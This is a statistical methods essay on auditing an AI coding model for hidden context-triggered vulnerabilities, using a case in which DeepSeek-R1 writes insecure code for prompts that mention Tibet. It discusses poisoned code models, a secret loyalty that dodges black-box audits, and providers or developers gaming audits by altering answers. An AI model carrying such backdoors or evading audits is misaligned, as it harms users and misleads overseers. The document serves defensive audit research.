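If the auditor reports one condition, it needs a 99.96% interval. If the auditor reports six, each needs a 99.75% interval. The auditor rules out a value only when the account against it reaches 2,400 in the first case or 400 in the second, the same thresholds as in e-BH. The guarantee holds regardless of how the auditor chose the conditions or how their results depend on each other.

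Corrected confidence sequences have the drawback of being wider than ordinary intervals. For 250 draws with an observed rate of 27.2%, an ordinary 95% interval is about ±5.5 points, while a corrected confidence sequence for a single reported condition is about ±12 points. Narrowing the corrected sequence to ±3 points would take about 4,300 draws of that condition.

### Weighting by the probability of sampling

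Weights like those described earlier for unequally sampled tasks can also correct the bias from adaptive allocation. The method is called inverse-probability weighting. Let e be the probability, given the earlier results, that the allocation rule picks condition c for the next draw. As *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) sets out, the estimate is

(1/T) × (sum of X/e over the draws of condition c),

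where T is the total number of draws across all conditions and X is 1 for a vulnerable answer and 0 for a secure one. A draw that had a 10% chance of going to the condition therefore counts ten times.

As with tasks, the auditor must know the probability of sampling each condition, and none can be zero. Greedy and upper-bound rules usually pick one condition with certainty, and a dropping rule gives dropped conditions a probability of zero. The auditor could reserve a tenth of the draws for random sampling across all 120 conditions, so that no probability falls below 1/1,200. But in an audit of 11,000 draws, one vulnerable answer sampled at that probability would add about 11 percentage points to the estimate for its condition.

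Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, address this instability. They start from an augmented estimate, in which each draw of the audit contributes

m + (X − m)/e if the rule sampled condition c, and m if it did not,

where m is a prediction of the condition's rate from earlier results. They then reweight these terms to limit how much each adds to the variance. With yes/no grades the prediction helps only a little, since a vulnerable answer still misses a prediction of 0.19 by 0.81.

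Weighting also does not correct the other two biases. Shin and colleagues noted in 2020 that existing corrections typically adjusted only for adaptive sampling and had no guarantees at stopping times.

### Inference on the selected winner

Other methods correct directly for choosing the largest result. Andrews and colleagues illustrate theirs with JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 US sites. One site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500, while the other 12 had small and insignificant effects. When the government tried to copy the program at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Yet the correction barely changed the actual San Jose estimate, so the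 winner's curse alone could not explain the failed replication.

The correction depends on how far the winner is ahead of the runner-up. The version in an earlier draft, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), conditions on the winner's result exceeding the runner-up's. The estimate is the true value at which, under that condition, a result at least as high as the observed one has a 50% probability. The table applies this method to a winner with 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, using a normal approximation.

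| Runner-up's vulnerable answers | Corrected rate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 55 (22.0%) | 27.1% |
| 65 (26.0%) | 23.4% |
| 67 (26.8%) | about 14% |

The last value is implausible and shows how unstable the method becomes when the top candidates have similar estimates. The intervals also become very wide. In an application to US neighborhoods, Andrews and colleagues found an average width of 21.5 percentile points for conditional intervals, compared with 1.1 for uncorrected ones. Their hybrid method keeps the conditional interval within one that covers all the candidates at once, and its intervals averaged 3.6 points. They recommend the hybrid unless the analyst needs a conditional guarantee.

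A conditional guarantee holds for the winner that the data selected, while an unconditional one holds on average over all the winners that could have been selected. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that a claim about a specific drug, made because that drug won, needs a conditional guarantee. The same reasoning applies to a public claim about Tibet. Their method slightly randomizes the choice of winner, which makes the intervals much shorter. In one of their examples, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long.

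*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents an unconditional alternative called the zoom correction. Candidates far behind the winner have little effect on the interval, so it approaches an ordinary one when the winner stands out. When there are many close competitors, the interval is about as wide as one that covers every candidate.

These methods start from estimates whose error distribution is at least approximately known. An equal split of draws provides such estimates, but an adaptive audit, in which the results also determine the number of draws, generally does not.

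Some analysts instead shrink every estimate towards the average, using a bell curve fitted to all the results. This is risky in an audit where most effects may be zero and a few large. In the neighborhood simulations, where the bell curve fitted imperfectly, intervals built this way contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

### A fresh confirmation sample

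The simplest remedy is to take new draws of the flagged condition and estimate its rate from those alone. The auditor fixes the condition, the number of draws and the grading method beforehand. The new draws had no influence on the choice of condition, so ordinary estimates and intervals are valid again. For a rate near 27% and a 95% margin of 3 points, the number of draws is

1.96² × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.03² ≈ 841,

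or about 850 in round numbers. This is a fifth of what the corrected confidence sequence needs.

An estimate of the uplift also needs a baseline. If the auditor already has 5,000 baseline draws, the margin grows only from 3 points to about 3.2. With no usable baseline, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,500 new draws from the condition and another 1,500 from the baseline. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, pairing draws from the same task would reduce the total from about 3,000 draws to about 1,400, or 700 pairs.

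In many fields, analysts can only get a separate sample by splitting their data, which makes the search worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, using only half the data to choose a site reduced the chosen site's average effect by over 25%. An auditor with a fixed copy of the model can instead search with the full budget and generate the confirmation sample afterwards.

The auditor has to complete the sample and publish the result, whatever it is. Stopping as soon as the rate looks high would bring back the stopping bias. Picking the highest of several confirmed conditions would also bring back the winner's curse, though in a milder form. If six conditions have the same true rate and 850 fresh draws each, the highest estimate will be about 2 percentage points too high on average.

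Confirmation is worth the extra draws when someone will use the number itself, for example in a published percentage, a comparison between models or a decision about whether the uplift exceeds a tolerance. Confirming one condition takes 850 draws, which adds about 8% to a search of 11,000. Confirming 20 conditions would take 17,000, more than the search itself, so the auditor might confirm only those to be named publicly, or accept a margin of 5 points, which takes about 300 draws per condition. If a client only wants to know which contexts to avoid, the flags from the search are enough. They are also enough for a backdoor that raises the rate from 5% to about 90%, since a true rate of 80% would hardly change the decision to reject the model.

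## What an audit supports when it finds nothing

When an audit flags no condition, the auditor may have run out of draws, stopped testing conditions that seemed unlikely to reach the threshold, or shown that every uplift tested is below a stated size. "No findings" could describe any of these outcomes, but a client needs an upper limit on the uplift to know how large an effect could still be there.

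### Running out of draws and giving up

With 250 draws per condition and a Bonferroni correction, equal rotation has about a 59% chance of missing a condition whose rate is 27.2%. If the auditor started out thinking there was a 50% chance that one of the 120 conditions had such an effect, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 37%.

Clinical trials can also miss real effects. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated 50,000 trials of a treatment that raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. With at most 200 patients per group, a betting test detected the effect in 72% of the trials. When the treatment raised the rate by 10 points, the test detected the effect in 29%.

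A futility stop ends sampling because a finding has become unlikely. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a rule that assumes the effect is the one the study was designed to detect, and stops when the predicted chance of rejecting the null falls too low. An auditor can ignore a futility stop and keep sampling, and *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) shows that doing so doesn't affect the error guarantees of a design based on e-values.

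A stop of this kind is a prediction about how the audit will end, and may be little evidence about the condition itself. Suppose a condition's account is at 1.5 after 240 of its 250 draws. Even ten vulnerable answers in a row would raise it only to about 54, far below the required 2,400, so the auditor may as well stop, even though an account of 1.5 is slight evidence of an effect.

The auditor can instead require evidence that the effect is absent. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) uses a second betting account, which grows as evidence accumulates against the hypothesis that the rate is at least some value worth detecting. The trial stops for futility when this account reaches 1/β. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of stopping for futility is at most β.

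Dropping a condition when its account falls to 1/5 works this way, with β = 20%, because the reverse account is 1 divided by the original. An auditor who drops all 120 conditions under this rule can say with 80% confidence that none has a rate of 27.2% or more. In the example above, the even chance would fall to about 17% or less.

### Upper limits on the uplift

The upper end of each condition's confidence sequence is an upper limit on that condition's uplift. The auditor can claim that every uplift is below the highest of the 120 limits without correcting for the number of conditions. If each limit is valid at 95%, the highest one can be too low for the worst condition only if that condition's own limit is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The auditor does need the correction if they pick out the conditions that look cleanest and make the claim only for those.

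Conditions dropped early have wide confidence intervals. After the 88 draws that a typical harmless condition gets under the 1/5 rule, an ordinary 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points, and it isn't strictly valid because the results determined when sampling stopped. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) provides a formula that gives a valid interval of about ±16 points after 88 draws and just under ±11 after 250.

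That formula is conservative because it ignores the variance of the results. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that intervals that adapt to the variance are narrower when a rate is far from 50%. For a rate of 19%, an adaptive interval tuned for about 88 draws would be roughly ±13 points. Even the best possible bet against each candidate rate would leave a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 30.5%, so an uplift of 11 points would remain possible.

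The table shows how many draws it takes to rule out smaller uplifts with 95% confidence, if every condition has a true rate of 19% and the auditor knows the baseline. The auditor samples each condition until its reverse account reaches 20. The figures ignore overshoot.

| Uplift ruled out for every condition | Average draws per condition | Total for 120 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 54 | 6,500 |
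| 10 points | 114 | 13,600 |
| 8.2 points | 164 | 19,700 |
| 5 points | 415 | 49,800 |
| 2 points | 2,425 | 291,000 |

Adaptive sampling also lets an auditor who finds nothing rule out smaller uplifts with fewer draws. When 30,000 draws are split equally among 120 harmless conditions, the highest count averages about 64 out of 250. The ordinary upper limit for that count is about 30%, so the auditor can typically rule out only uplifts above 11 points. An adaptive auditor can rule out uplifts above 8.2 points with 19,700 draws, because they keep sampling the conditions with high early counts and stop early on the rest.

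If a condition's rate is near 22.9%, the auditor may be unable to flag or clear it, because the account for that condition neither grows nor shrinks on average. The auditor should then report "undecided" and give the current upper limit.

If the auditor has to estimate the baseline rate, clearing a condition requires a cautious lower limit on the baseline instead of an upper one. With 5,000 baseline draws at 19%, the one-sided 99% lower limit is about 17.7%. To rule out an uplift of 8.2 points, the auditor must then show that the condition's rate is below 25.9%, which takes about 243 draws per condition instead of 164.

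Sokolova and Sokolov give a version for paired draws that needs no separate baseline estimate. To test whether the uplift is at least δ, the auditor multiplies the reverse account after each pair by

1 + λ(δ − D), with λ from 0 up to 1/(1 − δ),

where D is again the difference between the two grades. If the uplift is δ or more, the expected factor is at most 1. For a harmless condition and δ = 8.2 points, the account reaches 20 after about 280 independent pairs. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, about 125 same-task pairs are enough.

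### The model's null and the auditor's null

These limits apply to a fixed list of conditions. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what an auditor can conclude when they make up the list as they go. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that contains at least a share ε of all cases and has an average score V below a threshold q. They then set up two null hypotheses:

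- The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so V(S) ≥ q for every subgroup S with at least a share ε of the cases.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy finds a failure mode within its first m observations and stays on failing subgroups from then on. Formally, there is a time τ ≤ m such that V(Sₜ) < q for every t ≥ τ, where Sₜ is the subgroup picked at time t.

Rejecting the model's null means that the model has failed. Rejecting the auditor's null means that it has passed this particular audit.

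Both nulls can be false at once, when a failure mode exists but the auditor doesn't find it. Zhou and colleagues prove that this possibility disappears as m grows if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups the auditor picks eventually have average scores below q. In the limit, the two nulls are then complements, and passing the audit means the model has no failure mode.

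A second theorem shows that waiting is unavoidable. Any anytime-valid test of the auditor's null with error rate α has at most a probability α of correctly passing the model before observation m. This is because an auditor who will find a failure mode at observation m and one who never will can have identical results until then. A test likely to pass the model early for the auditor who never finds a failure mode would be just as likely to pass it for the auditor who does, where passing is an error.

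The auditor therefore runs two accounts, using one to bet against the model's null from the start and the other to bet against the auditor's null from observation m onwards. The audit stops as soon as either account reaches 1/α. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because at most one of the nulls can be true.

Once m is reached, passing still takes at least 17 correct answers if the accuracy threshold is 83%. The second account must reach 20, and each correct answer can multiply it by at most 1/0.83, or about 1.2. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger m when the stakes are high or failure modes may be rare. If the aim is to protect a typical user, m could match the number of test cases that user might try.

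From observation m onwards, the test uses a simplified null hypothesis that every subgroup picked from then on is failing. A pass means rejecting this hypothesis, which shows only that at least one of those subgroups met the threshold.

### How the double test performed

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and simulated whether a model answered each one correctly. They lowered the accuracy on chemistry questions to between 25% and 40% in the worst version and to between 60% and 77% in the mildest. Accuracy on other subjects stayed at or above the 85% threshold. Each audit could use up to 250 observations, with m = 40 and ε = 5%. They ran each setting 100 times.

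The adaptive auditor didn't know each question's subject. It trained small neural networks to predict accuracy from the text and retrained them after every result. It then sampled from the 5% of questions with the lowest predictions if those predictions were below the threshold, and otherwise explored more widely. The most powerful adaptive method also learned its bets from earlier results and split its initial money across many possible starting times, in case the auditor needed a while to find the problem. An auditor who knew the failure mode from the start could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 observations.

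Auditors with fixed plans did much worse. One sampled evenly from the known subgroups, and another followed predictions fitted beforehand to 30 extra results. Both often missed the failure mode and passed the faulty model. When the model had no failure mode, every method passed it at a high rate, but the adaptive auditors took longer to pass it because they were better at finding weak spots. Results were similar with m = 10 and m = 70.

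The second experiment used real data from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked each of 81 notes for 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. In 40 replicates of up to 400 observations, the adaptive auditor came to sample the inaccurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. Among the adaptive methods, the one that had done best on GPQA again had the highest power.

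Zhou and colleagues warn that people may take a pass from a weak auditor as proof that a model is robust. The pass is mathematically correct, since the model did pass that audit. But an auditor who tested DeepSeek-R1 only with prompts that mention football clubs and restaurants could pass the model no matter how it responds to prompts that mention Tibet.

Several of the allocation rules described earlier are not consistent in Zhou and colleagues' sense. An auditor who permanently drops conditions at 1/5 has up to a 20% chance of dropping the affected one, and more time doesn't reduce that chance. The 5% minimum share is also restrictive for security audits. Code for control systems in Tibet surely makes up far less than 5% of what people ask a coding model to write, so even an ideal auditor's pass wouldn't cover it.

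### From "no listed condition" to "no hidden behavior"

A client usually wants to know whether the model has any hidden behavior. To conclude that it has none from a clean result on a list of triggers, the auditor has to assume that any real trigger is on the list, that its effect is large enough to detect, that the grader can recognize that effect, and that the model behaves in the audit as it does in use.

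The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because a list of names can't contain every trigger. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned code models that are triggered by the formatting style of the developer's own code.

An auditor can draw conclusions about coverage if they pick the list at random from a larger, well-defined population of phrases. If 1% of the phrases in that population are triggers, a random list of 120 contains none of them about 30% of the time. A random list of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%. A hand-picked list may be better at catching likely triggers, but the auditor can't do this calculation with it.

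The auditor also has to test each phrase well enough. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study the search for any working trigger of a backdoored classifier. They give numbers of phrases and repeats that are sufficient for a random search:

phrases = ln(2/δ) / ρ, repeats = ln(4 × phrases/δ) / (2η²),

where ρ is the share of phrases that work, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and η is the smallest gap between any phrase's success rate and the cut-off. With ρ = 1% and δ = 5%, the search needs 369 phrases. For a backdoor that raises the vulnerability rate from 5% to 90%, with a cut-off halfway between, 29 repeats of each are sufficient, or about 10,700 draws. For an effect the size of the published Tibet result, the same formula gives about 1.1 million draws. The formula is conservative, but the contrast is real.

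The second assumption concerns the size of the effect, which is averaged over tasks. Suppose a trigger makes the model's password-storage code vulnerable every time but changes nothing else. If password storage is one of 50 tasks and its vulnerability rate was 19% without the trigger, the average rises by only 1.6 points. Ruling out an uplift that small in 120 conditions would take more draws than any row of the table above. An auditor who worries about particular tasks should set separate limits for those tasks.

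The third assumption fails if the grader misses the relevant flaws. Even when the grader's error rates are the same in every condition, the auditor has to divide the upper limit by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the error rates that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for Semgrep, a limit of 8.2 points on the graded uplift becomes about 37 points.

The fourth assumption is weakest when a provider answers through its own service. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), a provider could hide a disparity of one percentage point in a balanced audit of 400 queries by changing two answers. Auditing downloaded weights removes this possibility, but the audit can still differ from real use, for example if a coding agent finds the name in a license header instead of the system prompt.

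### A trigger that needs two contexts

Suppose the model writes vulnerable code only when a prompt mentions both a certain client and a certain place. An audit that tests each phrase separately could find nothing and report a correct, tight upper limit on the rate of vulnerable code for each phrase, without ever testing the combination that triggers it.

CrowdStrike's list has 24 phrases for clients and 8 for places or groups, which makes 192 possible pairs. If its 121 configurations included the bare prompt and all 32 single phrases, they covered 88 of these pairs and would have a 54% chance of missing a trigger placed on a pair chosen at random.

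The number of pairs grows quickly as the list of contexts gets longer. A list of 120 contexts has 7,140 pairs, and at 88 draws each the dropping rule would need about 630,000 draws. A strong backdoor takes far fewer draws to look for. In the earlier example, where the rate rises from 5% to 90%, the auditor could drop most harmless conditions after two or three draws, so testing every pair would take about 16,000.

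Adaptive sampling shortens this search only if half of the trigger has some effect by itself. One of Hwang and Seok's examples has 24 possible models, each with a different working trigger. If each query shows only whether the trigger worked, the searcher may need 23 queries, whatever order they choose. If a failed query also returns one of several labels, the worst case falls to 7 or 4 queries, depending on which models produce which labels. Hwang and Seok confirmed these numbers with trained image classifiers.

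A grade of "vulnerable" or "secure" is the least informative result. An auditor who also records the type of flaw, the judge's score and any refusal may notice partial reactions worth following up. The published Tibet effect may have been partly gradual in this way, since the control system alone may account for almost half of it.

Knowing one half of a trigger doesn't always help. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that fixed sets of audit prompts detected a hidden loyalty to a politician in 0% of cases until the auditors knew whom it favored.

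### A trigger that acts in 1% of cases

A trigger can also be on the list but work only occasionally. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that seeing an event of probability ε at least once, with probability 1 − η, takes about

ln(1/η) / ε

draws. For ε = 1% and η = 5%, this is about 300. A condition dropped after 88 draws would have shown the behavior at least once only 59% of the time.

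Seeing the behavior is much easier than recognizing it. If the trigger makes 1% of answers vulnerable and doesn't change the rest, the rate rises from 19% to 19.8%. An account with the best bet would need about 14,000 draws of that one condition to reach 20, and the auditor would have to know the baseline to within a small fraction of a percentage point. If the trigger produces a kind of flaw that never appears at baseline, such as a particular hidden password, one sighting may justify a closer look, which is another reason to record what each flaw was.

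Srivastava is mainly concerned with behavior that is rare in tests but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose an unnoticed cue appears in 1% of audit prompts but in every prompt from one client, and raises the vulnerability rate from 19% to 90%. Srivastava's lower bound on the worst-case average error of any estimate of that client's rate is

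(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where δ is the share of the client's prompts with the cue, L is the increase it causes and m is the number of draws. With 100 draws, the bound is 6.5 percentage points.

Choosing prompts adaptively doesn't help find the first trigger if triggers are scattered at random. Until the auditor hits one, the results give no information about which untested phrases are triggers, so the chance of a hit within m prompts is at most mε, where ε is the fraction of phrases that are triggers. If one phrase in 100,000 is a trigger, 30,000 prompts have at most a 30% chance of including one.

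### A developer who anticipates the audit

So far, this section has assumed that the developer does nothing to influence the audit. A developer can't change downloaded weights while the auditor samples them, but can prepare the model before release. If the list of conditions is public, the developer can make sure the model behaves well under them, perhaps with good intentions. A clean result is then weak evidence about other contexts. If the allocation rule and the tolerance are public too, the developer also knows roughly how large an effect the audit is likely to miss.

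If the auditor relies on an online service or on the developer's own reports, a clean result can depend on whether the developer knew when the checks would happen. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports to a regulator 12 times. A company that knew which reports the regulator would check showed no discrepancies in those reports but misreported in the other rounds. Choosing the checks at random removed this advantage only when the regulator kept the choice private. The experiments were synthetic, so they don't show how often real companies behave this way.

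For a sampling audit, this suggests publishing the method but keeping the list and the random choices private until sampling ends. A developer who knew them in advance might be able to reduce the chance of the audit finding something, though the false alarm guarantee would still hold.

It also makes sense to reserve some draws for conditions picked at random from a much larger population than the list. A developer who expects this has to make the model behave well across the whole population. Suppose the auditor reserves 1,100 of a search's 11,000 draws to look for strong backdoors like the one in the earlier example. At a little over two draws per phrase, this covers about 490 random phrases. If none is a trigger, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of the population's phrases trigger such a backdoor.

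The same reserve is of little use for detecting small effects. At 88 draws per phrase, it covers only 12 phrases, and if the audit found nothing, a fifth of the population could still have an effect as large as the published one for Tibet.

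## Reporting the stopping rule and the record so that others can check the result

In a follow-up to its main audit, CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 build a complete web application called "Uyghurs Unchained". CrowdStrike reports that it repeated the experiment "multiple times", that every version had severe flaws, and that 35% of the versions hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A reader can't tell how precise the 35% is. If it means 7 versions out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 59%. If it means 70 out of 200, the interval is about 28% to 42%. Neither interval is right if the researchers stopped when the count looked striking.

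### What each claim requires

| Claim | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A group-sequential test found an effect | The boundary or spending function, the planned total, the planned and actual looks, and the z-score at each look |
| An account reached its threshold | The null rate, the starting amount, every draw in order, and proof that each bet preceded its draw |
| Six conditions belong on an FDR list | The same information for every condition tested, including the unflagged ones |
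| The uplift is about 7 points | The planned size of a fresh sample or, for a weighted estimate, the probability of sampling the condition at each draw |
| A large uplift is unlikely | The upper limit for each condition and the rule for dropping conditions |

Whether a z-score counts as a finding depends on the plan, whereas an account of 3,000 means the same under any plan. The auditor should still give the reason for stopping, because it affects the bias of the observed rate. Readers who think the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence can ignore the reason.

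Drug regulators have detailed rules for this kind of reporting. Under ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), sponsors should specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the anticipated rule for each adaptation and the statistical methods before the trial starts. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they should then document the actual number and timing of the analyses. Comparing the plan with this record reveals any unplanned analysis. The 2020 extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for published trial reports, similarly calls for authors to describe the adaptations they planned and the decisions they made.

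ICH allows some departures from the plan. Suppose a sponsor plans to keep the more effective of two doses, but halfway through the trial the doses look equally effective and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the sponsor then departs from that plan. With betting accounts, an auditor can likewise depart from the allocation rule and still have valid results, as long as the record shows when the auditor did so.

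The ICH E20 guideline was apparently still a draft in mid-2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists a different document as the final guideline adopted and puts the next assembly in November. Commenters in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* ask for a clear definition of "interim analysis" and clearer expectations for version control. Auditors also need a definition of "interim analysis", because software may update 120 accounts after every draw. A sensible definition is any moment when a person or the allocation code could use the results to make a decision.

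Guidance on AI evaluations is more useful on logs than on stopping rules. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. The network's guidance excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An audit for context-dependent vulnerabilities is a propensity evaluation, but most of the advice on record-keeping still applies.

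### The record, field by field

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore publish the hash first and the file later, and readers can confirm that the file has not changed.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| **Before the first draw** | |
| Model | Hashes of the weight files, inference software and version, hardware, numerical precision, temperature, length limit |
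| Conditions | Exact wording, date of entry, starting amount or share of the error budget |
| Tasks | Exact text and the rule for picking the next one |
| Seeds | The source of the random numbers and the time it produced them |
| Code | Hashes of the code for allocation, betting and grading |
| Grading plan | Grader version, instructions, cut-off for "vulnerable", treatment of refusals |
| **For every draw** | |
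| Selection | Draw number, time, condition, probability of picking it, task |
| Bet | The value of λ, fixed before the answer exists |
| Answer | Full prompt and full output |
| Grade | The grade, the grader's version and its full output |
| Evidence | The condition's account after the draw |
| **At the end** | |
| Stopping | The reason for stopping and every departure from the plan |

The record includes numerical precision because the same model may run with its weights rounded to fewer bits, which can change its behavior. The auditor has no file to hash for a model behind an online service. Wang could identify commercial models only by their listed names and test dates, and counts this as a limitation.

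The date of entry shows whether the auditor named a condition before or after collecting its draws, and so which part of the error budget covers it. Labels on runs serve a similar purpose, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends marking each log as a debugging, development or final run. In a sequential audit, the auditor has to label the run before it begins, because otherwise they could call it debugging after seeing disappointing early results.

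The Network also recommends keeping the logs of both the judge and the tested model. Outsiders can then reanalyze the data, for instance with a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty. NIST applied such models to results from 22 language models and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Storage is a minor obstacle, since 17,000 answers with their reasoning would probably take up a few hundred megabytes.

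### Recomputing the evidence from five lines

The following extract comes from an invented audit of the running example. The auditor measured a baseline of 19% in 5,000 draws, and so tests each condition against the cautious upper limit of 20.3%. Every bet is λ = 0.43. The auditor samples the remaining conditions in rotation and drops each one when its account falls to 1/5. Only conditions 17 and 52 are left. Condition 17, the control system in Tibet, has produced 108 vulnerable answers in 396 draws, and its account is at 250.0. Condition 52, a healthcare provider, has produced 92 in 396, and its account is at 0.519.

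| Draw | Condition | Task | Bet | Result | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,202 | 17 | 31 | 0.43 | Vulnerable | 335.7 |
| 11,203 | 52 | 8 | 0.43 | Secure | 0.474 |
| 11,204 | 17 | 4 | 0.43 | Refusal | 306.4 |
| 11,205 | 52 | 27 | 0.43 | Secure | 0.433 |
| 11,206 | 17 | 46 | 0.43 | Vulnerable | 411.4 |

An outsider first calculates the two possible factors:

vulnerable: 1 + 0.43 × (1 − 0.203) = 1.34271

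not vulnerable: 1 + 0.43 × (0 − 0.203) = 0.91271

Condition 17 starts at 250.0, and 250.0 × 1.34271 = 335.7. The next line leaves its account unchanged, because that draw belongs to condition 52. The refusal counts as not vulnerable under the grading plan, so the account falls to 335.7 × 0.91271 = 306.4, and the last vulnerable answer raises it to 411.4. (The table is rounded, but the record should keep full precision.) Because the bet never changes, the outsider can also check the whole history of condition 17 at once. It has had 110 vulnerable answers in 399 draws, and

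1.34271¹¹⁰ × 0.91271²⁸⁹ = 411.4.

This confirms only the arithmetic. To check the choice of condition, the outsider runs the allocation code on the earlier lines and confirms that it picks condition 17 for draw 11,202. To check the choice of task, they repeat the random selection from the published seed. A common method is to hash the seed together with the draw number, divide the result by 50 and use the remainder to pick the task. To check the grades, they have to read a sample of the answers.

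Gaps in the draw numbers deserve particular attention because they may mean that draws were deleted. If the auditor had deleted the refusal in condition 17, that condition's account would have ended at 450.7 instead of 411.4. Deleting 20 refusals would make an account about six times too large.

### Showing that the bet came first

The extract doesn't prove that the auditor chose 0.43 before seeing the answers. If the bets follow a formula in the registered code, one time stamp before the first draw is enough, because anyone can recompute the later bets. An auditor who adjusts bets by judgment needs a time stamp for every adjustment. They can include the previous line's hash in each new line, so that changing any earlier line would change the latest hash. They can then send the latest hash to an independent time-stamping service before generating the next batch.

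An auditor who has downloaded the model's weights could still get around this by running the whole audit privately with 20 different seeds, registering a plan with the most incriminating seed, and then repeating that run as if it were new. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs is about 64%.

Election officials face the same problem in risk-limiting audits, which check a reported result by examining randomly chosen paper ballots. These audits guarantee a minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Observers would have little reason to trust the sample if one official could choose the seed alone. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed after the counties commit to their lists of ballots. Anyone can then work out which ballots the seed selects.

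The statistician Philip Stark's ALPHA method, published in 2023, tests the sampled ballots with a betting account much like those described here. In a two-candidate contest, the null hypothesis is that the reported winner received at most half of the votes. If the ballots examined so far suggest a share of 55%, the next vote for the winner multiplies the account by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The estimate changes as the audit proceeds but uses only earlier ballots. If the evidence stays too weak, officials can count every ballot by hand, but a model's auditor has no equivalent of a full count.

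The auditor can deposit the conditions, tasks and code before a public source, such as a witnessed dice roll, produces the seed. That seed then determines which tasks are used and the random choices the model makes while writing.

Ballots stay the same in a recount, but an outsider who reruns a model with the same seed may get different code. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. A dishonest auditor could also generate two answers and log only the worse one, which would raise an apparent rate from 19% to 34% without leaving any sign in the log. The best protection is for someone else to generate a fresh confirmation sample, which is probably easier than investigating how the auditor produced the original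 answers.

### Harmless and harmful changes

Audits rarely go exactly to plan. This table applies to audits that use betting accounts.

| Change | Effect on the false alarm guarantee |
|---|---|
| Stopping early, for any reason | None |
| Extending the budget and continuing the same accounts | None |
| Changing the allocation rule or the size of future bets | None |
| Changing the grader for future draws, equally for the condition and the baseline | None with paired draws; a fixed baseline needs measuring again |
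| Regrading past draws after seeing the results | Void |
| Restarting a losing account at 1 | Void, unless the plan set aside error budget for it |
| Leaving out conditions or inconvenient draws | Void |

The harmless changes affect only later steps in the audit. Zhou and colleagues likewise define an auditing strategy as a function of earlier results, and the auditor can keep adapting it. Changes more easily invalidate ordinary tests. ICH warns that changing a trial's target sample size because of the estimated effect can more than double the false alarm rate if the analysis ignores the change.

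Regrading even a few answers can seriously distort the result. In the example, changing one grade from secure to vulnerable multiplies the account by 1.34271/0.91271 = 1.47. Three such changes would take an account from 1,000 to about 3,180, past the threshold of 3,000 for a single finding. An auditor who rereads only the "secure" answers of a promising condition will probably find three that look doubtful.

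When the grader was in fact wrong, the auditor can publish the regraded results as a secondary analysis, keep the original account as the main result, and use the corrected grader from then on. If regrading lowers the account, the auditor can adopt the lower value, because reporting less evidence never creates a false alarm.

The risk of a false finding grows each time an auditor restarts an account. An account for a harmless condition that starts at 1 has about a 4% chance of reaching 20 before it falls to 1/5. If the auditor opens a new account each time one falls to 1/5, up to ten in total, the chance that one of them reaches 20 is about a third.

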